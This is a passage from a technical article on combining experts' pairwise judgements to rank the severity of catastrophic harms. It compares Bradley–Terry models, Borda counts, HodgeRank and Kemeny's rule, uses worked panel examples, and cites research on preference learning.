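Five harms make ten sets of three. Eight of these are transitive (3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0, counted from each harm's wins), which leaves two circular triads: V, W, Y and V, X, Y. Both come from the answer that Y is worse than V, and reversing that answer gives the order V, W, X, Y, Z.

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistency in 1940. The University of Tübingen gives the formula in its documentation for a program that analyses paired comparisons:

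ζ = 1 − T / Tmax

Tmax is the largest possible number of circular triads, which is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A coefficient of 1 means the answers contain no cycles. For five harms Tmax is 5, so the expert in the example scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The nine experts who compared ships in van Dorp's example scored between 0.63 and 0.97.

### Testing against random answers

Kendall also described a test of whether an expert has fewer circular triads than someone answering at random. Five harms have ten pairs, so there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and 480 of them contain two circular triads or fewer. Someone answering at random would therefore do at least as well as the expert in the example 47% of the time. Five harms are too few for this test, since even random answers would contain no circular triads 12% of the time. With six harms, the figure is about 2%.

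Passing the test shows only that the expert wasn't guessing throughout. Failing it is also hard to interpret, because coin tossing treats all the harms as evenly matched, and they rarely are. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya worked out what to expect when some items are stronger than others. They use a slightly different denominator, so that coin tossing scores 0 on average however short the list is. (The expert with five harms would score 0.2 on this version instead of 0.6.)

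One of their examples is a Bradley–Terry model with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model has a strict order, so it has no built-in cycles, but its coefficient is only about 0.33 because many of the items are close and the answers are noisy. In another example, three groups of equal size beat each other in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, and items in the same group are evenly matched. On a long list, a quarter of the sets of three are circular, the same share as with coin tossing, so the coefficient is 0 in both cases. A low coefficient therefore doesn't show whether an expert is guessing or firmly holds cyclic views.

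The margin of error also depends on whether some items take part in more cycles than others. When a list doubles in length, the typical variation in the number of circular triads grows by a factor of about 2.8 if each judgement is a coin toss, but usually by about 5.7 if some items take part in more cycles. A margin calculated from coin tossing is therefore too narrow for most real lists. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya provide a confidence interval that allows for this difference, and in simulations it contained the true coefficient 93% to 98% of the time. But those simulations used 1,000 items, and the interval may be less accurate for a list of 24 harms.

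### Repeating the questions

A single round of answers can't show why an expert produced a cycle. To find out, the organiser has to ask the same expert to compare some of the same pairs again.

| Cause | Circular triads in one expert's answers | If the expert answers again |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Some | The cycle usually disappears |
| A fixed rule that switches attributes | Some | The same cycle returns |
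| A change of emphasis | Some, if it happens partway through | The answers follow the new emphasis |
| Consistent experts who disagree | None | The same order returns |
| A range of outcomes | Some, unless the expert pictures outcomes consistently | The same cycle returns if the expert compares odds |

Repeating every pair as often as Tversky did would be impractical for a long list. With 24 harms, 20 rounds would take each expert about 38 hours at 25 seconds a pair. Repeating only the pairs that form a cycle is more realistic. Someone guessing would give the same three answers again one time in eight, and twice in a row one time in 64.

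The expert may remember the earlier answers, so Tversky mixed in irrelevant gambles, and Regenwetter and colleagues never repeated a pair within five questions from the same set. PAIRCOMP, a U.S. Forest Service program, repeats a person's inconsistent choices unannounced, mixed with ten randomly chosen consistent ones. The consistent choices show how often the person changes an answer even when it didn't conflict with the others. *An enquiry into the method of paired comparison* (Brown and Peterson, 2009) describes a procedure for isolating the inconsistent choices.

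Most of these inconsistencies seem to be errors. In *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, Peterson and Brown (1998) had people choose between goods and sums of money. People reversed most of their inconsistent choices when asked again, and the choices as a whole supported transitivity.

Repeating the comparisons can't show whether the experts hold different values or picture different outcomes, because in both cases each expert may give the same consistent order again. Circular triads and the limit on a panel's votes can't distinguish the two causes either. The organiser could ask the experts for their reasons, or rewrite the descriptions so that each specifies a single outcome and run the comparison again. If the cycle disappears, the descriptions were probably the cause.

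## What does the Bradley–Terry model do with a cycle?

When the majorities form a cycle, the Bradley–Terry scores have to contradict at least one of them. If the experts compare every pair equally often, the scores rank the harms by how many comparisons each one won, which is the same order as the Borda count.

### Why the order follows the wins

Let wij be the number of times experts judged harm i worse than harm j, nij the number of times they compared the two, and pij the model's probability that an expert judges i worse. The logarithm of the likelihood is the sum, over all pairs, of

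wij ln pij + wji ln(1 − pij)

If θi rises slightly, this term changes at a rate of wij − nijpij, which is harm i's actual wins over j minus its expected wins. At the maximum, these differences add up to zero for every harm, so

Σj wij = Σj nijpij

The left side is the harm's total wins, and the right side is the expected number under the model. The likelihood depends on the votes only through each harm's total wins, so it makes no difference which other harms it beat.

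Now suppose the experts compare every pair n times, and each harm is also compared with itself n times, earning half a win each time. The self-comparisons add n/2 to every harm's total, so the order stays the same. Harm i's expected wins are then n times the sum of 1/(1 + exp(−(θi − θj))) over every harm j on the list, including i itself. This sum is the same function of θi for every harm and increases with θi, so a harm with more wins must have a higher score.

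*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the same result for unlimited data from randomly chosen pairs. Its version includes a penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite.

### The nine-expert panel

In the nine-expert panel, A (the pathogen release) wins 6 comparisons against B (the grid attack) and 4 against C (the election disinformation), for a total of 10. B also wins 10, with 3 against A and 7 against C, while C wins 7, with 5 against A and 2 against B. The model therefore gives A and B equal scores. The fitted model has to reproduce C's 7 wins in 18 comparisons against two equally strong opponents, so the odds against C are 11 to 7 in each comparison, and its score is ln(11/7) ≈ 0.45 below theirs.

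The model gives a 61% chance that an expert judges A worse than C, although five of the nine experts judged C worse. It also treats A and B as equally severe, although six of the nine judged A worse. It agrees with the majority only in ranking B as worse than C.

| Judgement | Actual votes | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 6 | 4.5 |
| B worse than C | 7 | 5.5 |
| C worse than A | 5 | 3.5 |

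Every prediction is off by 1.5 votes. The errors cancel in each harm's total, because the harm gets 1.5 more votes than predicted against one opponent and 1.5 fewer against the other.

Very different votes can therefore give the harms identical scores. Suppose a panel votes 5–4 for A over B, 6–3 for B over C and 5–4 for A over C. Its majorities are transitive, but the harms again have 10, 10 and 7 wins. They also have 10, 10 and 7 wins if the panel votes 6–3 for B over A, 5–4 for C over B and 7–2 for A over C, even though these majorities form a cycle in the opposite direction.

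The organiser can detect the problem from the votes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the model fits exactly only if the odds for every pair equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one for each item. The odds around any circle of three items then multiply to 1, because each number appears once on the top of a fraction and once on the bottom. For the nine experts, the product is 6/3 × 7/2 × 5/4 = 8.75. For the earlier panel, which voted 6–3, 6–3 and 7–2 without a cycle, it is 6/3 × 6/3 × 2/7 = 1.14.

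Nine experts are too few to rule out chance, though. If each answer were an independent draw from a Bradley–Terry model, panels with these win totals would still have a majority cycle about 23% of the time. (Real experts' answers aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

### Overruling a majority without a cycle

The model can also overrule a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose three of five experts rank the harms A, B, C from most to least severe, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Three of the five judge A worse than both B and C, and all five judge B worse than C, so the majorities give the order A, B, C.

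A has 6 wins, B has 7 and C has 2, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. It gives a 42% chance that an expert judges A worse than B, although 60% of the panel did. B leads because every expert judged it worse than C.

If the organiser drops C from the list, only the 3–2 vote between A and B remains, and A comes first, even though no expert has changed their mind about A or B. So the model breaks Arrow's condition that a rule should rank each pair solely by how the experts ordered that pair. The organiser could also increase B's lead by adding more harms like C, because each one would give B five more wins and A only three.

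*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in tests of robot-control programs. One version of the Bradley–Terry model placed a program called PG-Diff above another called π0 when it ranked four programs, but below π0 when it ranked seven. The evaluation data on those two programs were the same both times.

### Pairs compared unequally often

If the experts compare some pairs more often than others, the model's ranking may not follow the number of wins. This is partly an advantage. A harm compared mostly with mild ones will win many comparisons, but its expected number of wins is also high, so each win raises its estimated severity less.

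However, the organiser's choice of pairs can then change the order. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit minimises a weighted average, over all pairs, of

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the true probability that one item beats the other and q is the model's probability. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. The weight on each pair is how often people compare it. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, it can match every pair at once, so the weights make no difference to the answer it approaches as data accumulate. If the judgements are cyclic, it has to miss on some pairs, and it misses least on the pairs that people compare most.

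Suppose the organiser finds 90 experts instead of nine for one pair, and they split in the same proportions as before. The table shows the fitted scores, with the lowest set to zero.

| Pair with 90 experts | Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B tie, then C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| A and B | A, B, C | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0 |
| B and C | B, A, C | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0 |
| C and A | B, C, A | 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

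The pathogen release ranks first in one case and last in another, although the proportions are the same. An adaptive design can affect the ranking in the same way. Collecting more answers under the same design would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't remove this effect.

### Which voting rules the model obeys

Social choice theorists judge voting methods by axioms, which are conditions a reasonable method might be expected to meet. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V against four axioms and found that the models satisfy two of them and violate the other two.

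The first axiom the model's rankings satisfy is Pareto efficiency. If A beats B and also does better than B against every other harm, A can't rank below B. So when every expert judges every pair and they all agree that A is more severe than B, the model won't rank B above A.

The scores also satisfy monotonicity. An extra vote for A over B can only raise A's score relative to every other harm's, and can only lower B's. Proving this was harder than it sounds, because one extra vote shifts all the scores at once and can even swap the order of two harms that weren't part of the comparison.

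The models fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the ranking to match the majority preferences whenever those preferences are transitive. In Noothigattu and colleagues' example, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for a, 0.32 for b and −1.26 for c, so b ranks first even though a beat it. If b had beaten c by only 4 to 1, a and b would have tied.

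Such failures aren't especially rare. Noothigattu and colleagues sampled transitive majorities over three items, with each winning share equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%. The Bradley–Terry order contradicted a majority in 16.6% of cases. Real panels won't follow that distribution, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such failures would occur with expert panels.

The fourth axiom, separability, requires that a harm ranked above another in two sets of data also rank above it when the sets are merged. The Bradley–Terry model can violate this. Suppose one panel judges A worse than C by 6 to 4 and C worse than B by 100 to 1. Another also judges A worse than C by 6 to 4, but judges B worse than A by 100 to 1. The model ranks A above C for each panel. In the combined data, the large majorities for C over B and B over A lead it to rank C above A. Noothigattu and colleagues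 consider this sensible, and they seem right, because neither panel had the other's evidence. An organiser can avoid such reversals by having each panel compare all its pairs equally often. The Bradley–Terry order then follows the number of wins, and a harm with more wins than another in both panels also has more in total.

The model's guarantees are weaker if it calculates scores from features of the items. An organiser might do this to score new harms that no expert has compared, using a weighted sum of deaths, costs and recovery time. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that a Bradley–Terry model of this kind can fail Pareto efficiency as well as majority consistency, even if every pair is compared equally often.

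Their proof uses three items and a near-copy of each. Every voter ranks the copy of one item above the original, but the fitted weights put the original above the copy. Because the two have almost identical features, ordering them correctly improves the fit very little, and much less than choosing weights that suit the larger differences between the other items. Ge and colleagues also construct a voting rule that satisfies both axioms.

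### Breadth of support

The best argument for the Borda order is that it uses more of the experts' answers than a majority vote between two harms does. In the five-expert example, everyone ranks B first or second, while two of the five rank A last. B is therefore a reasonable top choice if the organiser wants a list the whole panel can accept. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the trade-off similarly, saying that the models follow a strong preference even if that means overriding a weaker majority elsewhere.

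If every pair has the same number of comparisons, the model also never ranks last a harm that beats each of the others by majority. Such a harm wins more than half of its comparisons. The average harm wins exactly half, so at least one other harm must win less than half and score lower.

The defence is strongest if the experts are making noisy estimates of the same underlying severity, because the B–C comparisons are then evidence about how B compares with A. If the experts disagree because they value different things, a unanimous vote that B is worse than C is no evidence about whether deaths from a pathogen matter more than a blackout. The Borda order is then a compromise, and a different list of harms could have produced a different one.

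### Hidden reasons for disagreement

Breadth of support also differs from strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues study what happens when comparisons depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the answers but isn't in the data used to fit the scores, such as which expert answered, what criterion they had in mind or the day of the week.

They show that each item's Borda count is the average of its percentile positions on the separate scales that people use, so the count depends only on how each expert orders the items, not on how far apart the expert places them.

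Suppose the three experts who put A first in the five-expert example believe it would do a thousand times as much harm as B, while the other two think all three harms are about equally bad. On average, the panel considers A by far the worst, but B still comes first because the comparisons haven't changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover the order of average severity from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons.

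The Bradley–Terry order normally matches the order of the harms' averages if the experts' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every harm, and vary independently from one harm to another. A match is less likely on a list that mixes well-understood accidents with speculative catastrophes, because opinions about the catastrophes probably vary much more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on the users' comparisons learns to leave this information out, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the money. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the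 most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

The same concern applies to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the usual training objectives as Borda-like voting rules, which can fail to choose an option that beats each of the others head to head.

The Borda count also gives experts a reason to answer dishonestly, and an expert whose budget depends on the ranking might be tempted to do so. In the nine-expert panel, A and B tie with 10 wins each. If one of the four experts who rank the harms A, B, C pretends to think C is worse than B, B drops to 9 wins and A alone comes first.

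One way to detect hidden context is to estimate a spread for each item as well as a score. Siththaranjan and colleagues' simplest version uses Thurstone's full formula with the correlation set to zero. They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Differences between the answers' average scores accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. The lower figure revealed the conflict between the two criteria, even though the method used no information about which one applied to each comparison.

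For a severity panel, a large spread would suggest that experts disagree about a harm. But this version, like Thurstone's, can't reproduce a majority cycle. A second version estimates the probability of each of several fixed levels instead of assuming a normal distribution. It can produce cycles like the one among the three hazards with varying death tolls.

### Rare catastrophes

Comparisons can give the wrong order even if the items have a measurable average and there is no disagreement about values. Badithela and colleagues construct an example with three robot-control programs, each scored from 0 to 1 on how much of a task it completes:

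- The first scores 1 in 30% of trials and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.3.
- The second scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7.
- The third scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, for an average of 0.85.

The third program has the best average, but the second beats it whenever the second completes the task, which happens in 70% of trials. The second also wins 70% of its comparisons with the first if ties count as half a win. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks the second program first. More data reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting this mistake.

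The same thing could happen with hazards that are usually mild but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose hazard R kills 10 people 95% of the time and a million the other 5%, while hazard S always kills 1,000. If experts picture each of R's outcomes as often as it would occur, S wins 95% of the comparisons and leads by ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9 on the Bradley–Terry scale. But R kills about 50,000 people on average, 50 times as many as S. R's score would be the same even if its worst outcome were a billion deaths.

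If experts compared average tolls, R would rank first, but the ranking would mix severity with likelihood. For a severity ranking, it is better to list R's usual and catastrophic outcomes as separate items. The catastrophic outcome would then rank above S, and the usual outcome below S.

Badithela and colleagues argue that if performance can be measured directly, averaging the measurements is better than converting them into wins and losses. They contrast athletics, where officials can rank runners by their times, with football, where a team's overall ability is never observed directly. By the same reasoning, an organiser who cares only about deaths should rank harms by estimated deaths. Comparisons are more useful for harms such as a blackout and a rigged election, which have no common measure.

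### Measuring the cycle

When votes form a cycle, an organiser can measure how much of the voting pattern a single order explains, rather than forcing the votes into that order. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method for this, known as HodgeRank. It splits the majority margins into a part that comes from differences in scores and a part that is cyclic.

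The method uses least squares to choose the scores whose differences best fit the margins. If the experts compare every pair equally often, each harm's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of harms. In the nine-expert panel, A has a margin of 3 over B and −1 over C, so its score is 2/3. B's score is (−3 + 5)/3 = 2/3, and C's is (1 − 5)/3 = −4/3. Subtracting the score differences from the margins leaves the cyclic part.

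| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority margin | 3 | 5 | 1 | 35 |
| Score part | 0 | 2 | −2 | 8 |
| Cyclic part | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |

The two sums of squares add up to the total, 35, so the cyclic part accounts for 27/35, or 77%, of the pattern. For the panel that voted 6–3, 6–3 and 7–2 without a cycle, the share is less than 1%. For the panel with the cycle, HodgeRank gives the same order as the Bradley–Terry model, with A and B tied above C, but shows that this order explains less than a quarter of the pattern in the votes. Jiang and colleagues call such a check a "certificate of reliability" for a ranking.

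The cyclic part can be large even when the majorities don't form a cycle. In the five-expert example, the majorities are transitive but the cyclic share is 31%. The share also depends on the length of the list. If every expert answered by tossing a coin, it would average about a third for three harms but about 92% for 24, because a longer list has many more possible cycles. An organiser should therefore compare the observed share with the share expected from random answers on the same list.

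If some pairs have no comparisons, HodgeRank can divide the cyclic part further into local and global cycles. Local cycles run around three items that experts have compared with one another. Global cycles run around longer loops that can't be split into such triples, as when experts compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that when cycles are mostly local, the order of neighbouring items is unreliable but the broad order still holds. In their example, food lovers can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. A severity panel might similarly agree that every epidemic on its list is worse than every data leak, even though its votes within each group form cycles.

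HodgeRank is quick to compute because it uses least squares, while Kemeny's rule can be very slow on long lists. But the cyclic share doesn't indicate how certain the result is. The share would be 77% whether nine or 9,000 experts had voted in the same proportions.

### A Bradley–Terry model that allows cycles

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, combine HodgeRank's split with a statistical model that measures uncertainty. For three harms, the basic version of their model is

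log-odds of A over B = θA − θB + c

log-odds of B over C = θB − θC + c

log-odds of C over A = θC − θA + c

If c is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The nine-expert votes fit exactly with c = 0.72, and the cyclic part then accounts for 75% of the pattern, close to HodgeRank's figure. But A and B no longer tie. B leads by only 0.03, because converting votes to log-odds gives extra weight to lopsided results such as B's 7–2 win over C. Okahara and colleagues point out that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to cyclic data doesn't exactly recover the score part of the log-odds, even if the experts compare every pair equally often.

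For 24 harms, the model needs 253 cyclic terms as well as the scores, which gives it enough parameters to fit any set of votes perfectly, including the noise. It therefore uses a prior that pulls the cyclic terms towards zero unless the data strongly support them. If the judgements are close to transitive, it behaves much like the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The results include the probability that the harms have any consistent order, in the sense of weak stochastic transitivity. They also include two summaries for cases where the harms may not have one. The first is a ranking in blocks, which places one block above another only if the evidence supports that direction for every pair of harms with one from each block. The second is a diagram with an arrow for each pair whose direction is well supported, even if the arrows form a cycle. If 9,000 experts voted in the same proportions as the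 nine, the ranking would put all three harms in one block, and the diagram would show the cycle.

The extended version can also attribute part of a cycle to known features of the pairs. In simulations, it recovered the score and cyclic parts accurately, and its uncertainty intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. Okahara and colleagues also applied it to two datasets on animal dominance, where it separated the cycles explained by known features from those that were not.

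These tests don't show how well the model would work on experts' judgements of harm. The model assumes that answers about different pairs are independent, which is doubtful when the same few experts judge every pair. It also doesn't allow ties. It can estimate a result for a pair that nobody compared, but Okahara and colleagues warn that such estimates are extrapolations.

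## How do Kemeny's rule and its relatives break a cycle?

Kemeny's rule chooses the order that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. John Kemeny proposed it in 1959, using a measure now usually called the Kendall distance, which counts the pairs that two orders rank in opposite directions. The orders A, B, C and A, C, B are at distance 1 because they differ only on B and C. Reversing an order of n items gives the largest possible distance, n(n − 1)/2.

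Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the experts' comparisons in total. The number of an expert's comparisons that a ranking contradicts is called its distance from that expert's order. Experts who give cyclic answers have no such order, but the organiser can still count the comparisons a ranking contradicts.

### Scoring the six orders

Four of the nine experts rank the harms A, B, C, so their distance from that order is 0. The three who rank them B, C, A each disagree with it on two pairs, as do the two who rank them C, A, B. The total distance is 4 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10, so the order agrees with 17 of the panel's 27 comparisons.

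| Order | Comparisons respected | Comparisons contradicted | Majorities overruled (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 17 | 10 | C over A (1) |
| B, C, A | 15 | 12 | A over B (3) |
| B, A, C | 14 | 13 | A over B (3), C over A (1) |
| C, A, B | 13 | 14 | B over C (5) |
| A, C, B | 12 | 15 | B over C (5), C over A (1) |
| C, B, A | 10 | 17 | A over B (3), B over C (5) |

Kemeny's rule therefore ranks the pathogen release first, the grid attack second and the election disinformation last. This ranking goes against the 5–4 majority that judged the disinformation worse than the release, but agrees with the 6–3 and 7–2 majorities on the other two pairs. The Bradley–Terry model also put the disinformation last, but it tied the release with the grid attack.

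Kemeny left open whether to minimise the sum of the distances, which gives a kind of median, or the sum of their squares, which gives a kind of mean. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, argues for the median with an example of 41 voters, 21 of whom rank three options a, b, c, while 11 hold the exact opposite order. The mean ranking is b, a, c, even though more than half the voters chose a, b, c, because squaring gives extra influence to the voters furthest from everyone else. "Kemeny's rule" now normally refers to the median.

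### Removing the weakest arrows

The same calculation can be done on a diagram with an arrow from the winner of each majority vote to the loser, labelled with the margin. For the nine-expert panel, the arrows run from A to B (3), from B to C (5) and from C to A (1), forming a cycle.

Any ranking contradicts at least the minority on each pair, which here makes 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 comparisons. Each majority it overrules adds its margin to that count, so the ranking A, B, C contradicts 9 + 1 = 10. Minimizing the number of contradicted comparisons is therefore the same as minimizing the total margin of the overruled majorities.

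Kemeny's rule is also equivalent to deleting the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle. Computer scientists call finding this set the minimum weighted feedback arc set problem. After the deletion, the items can be listed so that every remaining arrow points down the list.

With three items in a cycle, the solution is to delete the majority preference with the smallest margin. Young takes an example from Condorcet's 1785 essay in which 60 voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. The first majority is the narrowest, so deleting it gives the order b, c, a. According to Young, Condorcet seems to have become confused when there were more than three options, and did not find the general rule.

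If the majorities don't form a cycle, none of them needs to be deleted, and the ranking follows them all. In the five-expert example, where the Bradley–Terry model put B first, Kemeny's rule gives the ranking A, B, C, which agrees with 11 of the 15 comparisons.

### The most likely true order

One justification for the rule treats the experts as fallible judges of a real order. Suppose that each answer is correct with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that the answers are independent. If a ranking respects s of the panel's 27 comparisons, the probability of the votes, assuming that ranking is the true one, is proportional to

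p^s (1 − p)^(27 − s)

Because p is larger than 1 − p, this is highest for the ranking that agrees with the most comparisons. Kemeny's rule therefore finds the most likely ranking. In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, Young (1988) credits Condorcet with this idea.

If p is 0.6, each extra comparison that a ranking agrees with makes the votes 1.5 times as probable. The votes are therefore 1.5² = 2.25 times as probable under A, B, C as under B, C, A. If all six orders were equally plausible before the vote, A, B, C now has a probability of 47% and B, C, A has 21%. So even if the rule's assumptions hold, its answer for this panel is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

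The calculation still supports overruling the 5–4 vote, because the three orders that put A above C have a combined probability of 67%. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C, so the two larger majorities are indirect evidence that A is worse than C. Together they outweigh a direct vote with a margin of 1.

Each of the nine experts has a transitive order, so an expert's answers aren't independent of one another. A model proposed by Colin Mallows in 1957 avoids this problem by assigning probabilities to whole orders. Each extra unit of Kendall distance from the true order makes an expert's order less likely by the same factor. Kemeny's rule still gives the most likely order under this model, and a factor of 1.5 gives the same percentages as before.

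The most likely order doesn't always begin with the harm most likely to be the worst. In the five-expert example, suppose each answer has a 55% chance of being correct. A, B, C is the most likely single order, at 29%, but the two orders that start with B have a combined probability of 44%, compared with 40% for the two that start with A. B is more likely than A to be the worst harm whenever experts are right less than about 59% of the time. An accuracy of 73% best fits these five experts' votes, however, and that would favour A. Young acknowledges that Borda's rule is sometimes better for identifying the top option.

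An organiser who wants as few pairs as possible in the wrong order might also choose a different ranking. De Weerdt, Gerding and Stein (2016), in *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error*, looked for the ranking with the smallest expected distance from the truth, which can differ from the most likely ranking. In their experiments, Copeland's method, which ranks items by how many majority votes they win, had a smaller error than Kemeny's rule. Copeland's method would leave the nine-expert panel's harms tied, because each wins one majority vote and loses one.

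### Are all comparisons equally reliable?

A single p for every pair of harms is implausible. Almost every expert would judge an epidemic worse than a misdirected email, but they might easily disagree about a blackout and a large fraud. If p were 0.95 to suit the easy pair, nine experts would produce a 5–4 vote or a wrong majority only about once in 1,600 tries, even on the hard pair. If p were 0.6 to suit the hard pair, four experts in ten would judge the email worse than the epidemic.

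Mallows's model is more realistic than this, because its experts are more reliable about harms that are further apart in the order. With a factor of 1.5, an expert ranks two neighbouring harms correctly 60% of the time, but ranks the top and bottom harms on a list of 24 correctly 99.9% of the time. However, reliability depends on how many other harms lie between the two, and so partly on what the organiser happened to put on the list. The model treats two neighbours as equally hard to compare whether one is slightly worse than the other or a thousand times worse. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* relaxes the assumption of equal probabilities.

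In the Bradley–Terry model, experts pick the more severe harm more reliably when the severity scores are further apart, so a larger majority indicates a larger difference in severity. In the five-expert example, the unanimous vote for B over C therefore lifts B above A, whereas Kemeny's rule uses that vote only to place B above C.

Experts may also differ in reliability. Young weights the vote of an expert who is right with probability p by ln(p/(1 − p)), so someone who is right 90% of the time should have about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. Young's example is a central bank whose members have track records on inflation. Experts on AI catastrophes have no comparable record, so equal weights are probably the best an organiser can do.

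### Kemeny's rule as a compromise

The nine experts may disagree because they value different things, in which case there is no true order for them to estimate. A second justification, from the axioms of social choice theory, doesn't need one. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies three conditions. (The journal version appeared in 1978.)

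- **Neutrality:** the rule treats all items alike.
- **Consistency:** if two separate panels arrive at the same order, merging them gives that order too.
- **The Condorcet condition:** an item never ranks immediately below another that it beats by majority. If the vote between two neighbours is tied, swapping them gives an equally good order.

The Borda count fails the last condition in the five-expert example, where it ranks B immediately above A.

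Consistency applies only to complete orders. Suppose 18 experts on one panel vote in the same proportions as the nine, so the panel's Kemeny order is A, B, C. On a second panel, 11 experts rank the harms A, C, B and 10 rank them C, A, B, so its order is A, C, B. Both panels put A first. But when the panels are merged, C beats A by 20 to 19 and B by 25 to 14, so C comes first. Young and Levenglick show that such reversals can occur under any rule that always picks a winner, even when there is a cycle, and that picks the item that beats every other by majority whenever there is one.

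Kemeny's rule also limits how much the other harms on the list affect the order of any two. Removing harms from the top or bottom of the finished ranking leaves the rest in the same order, a property Young calls local independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the nine-expert ranking, A stays above B if the organiser drops C, and B stays above C if the organiser drops A. But removing B from the middle leaves only the 5–4 vote between A and C, and C moves above A. Arrow's theorem implies that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

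Kemeny's rule minimises total disagreement regardless of how that disagreement is shared among the experts, so the result may not be a fair compromise. The order A, B, C is exactly what the largest camp wanted, and it contradicts each of the other five experts on two of their three comparisons. The order B, A, C contradicts seven of the experts on only one comparison each, but the remaining two on all three. If more than half of a panel holds the same order, Kemeny's rule returns that order whatever the others think.

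### Finding the best order

Three harms can be ordered in only six ways, but 24 harms can be ordered in about 6 × 10²³ ways, too many to score one by one. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every long list, and one exists only if P = NP. Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier report in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation* that the problem is hard even with only four orders to combine. This matters little for a typical severity panel, because computers can find the exact answer for a few dozen harms.

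Dynamic programming finds the best order for every small group of harms and uses the results to solve larger groups. A group's best score with harm x at the bottom is the best score for the rest of the group plus the total number of votes that another harm in the group is worse than x. The program tries every harm at the bottom and keeps the best result. A list of 24 harms has about 17 million groups. In recent timings, the method took 0.44 seconds for 18 items, which suggests well under a minute for 24.

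Each extra harm doubles the number of groups, so longer lists need integer programming. For every pair of harms, the program has a variable x(a, b), which is 1 if a ranks above b and 0 otherwise. It maximises the number of comparisons respected, subject to two rules:

x(a, b) + x(b, a) = 1

x(a, b) + x(b, c) + x(c, a) ≤ 2

The second rule prevents cycles of three, which also rules out longer ones.

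In *Experiments with Kemeny ranking*, Ali and Meilă (2012) tested 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms. A commercial integer-programming solver found the exact answer in every test, including web-search problems with around 300 items. Combining 100 almost random orders of 50 items took about 20 seconds on an eight-core machine of the time. Betzler and colleagues also found exact solutions to real problems with more than 100 items by first simplifying the data.

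Sorting by Borda count was much faster than integer programming, and in Ali and Meilă's tests its orders contradicted at most 2.5% more comparisons than the best possible order. When that isn't good enough, they recommend local search, which keeps moving items to better positions until no single move helps. An organiser with 24 harms doesn't need these shortcuts, and an exact solution avoids arguments about whether a different approximation would have ranked the harms differently.

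### A fast method for some cycles

A method from November 2026 can solve a related problem almost instantly if the cycles have a simple enough structure. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, weight each pair by the log-odds of the votes instead of the margin. They assume that each item i can be described by two numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, such that

log-odds of i over j = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

If every y equals 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the x values as scores. Other values of y allow cycles. The method treats the items as arrows laid end to end on a flat surface and adds one more arrow that returns the path to its start. Sorting all the arrows by direction and reading them off from the added one gives the best order.

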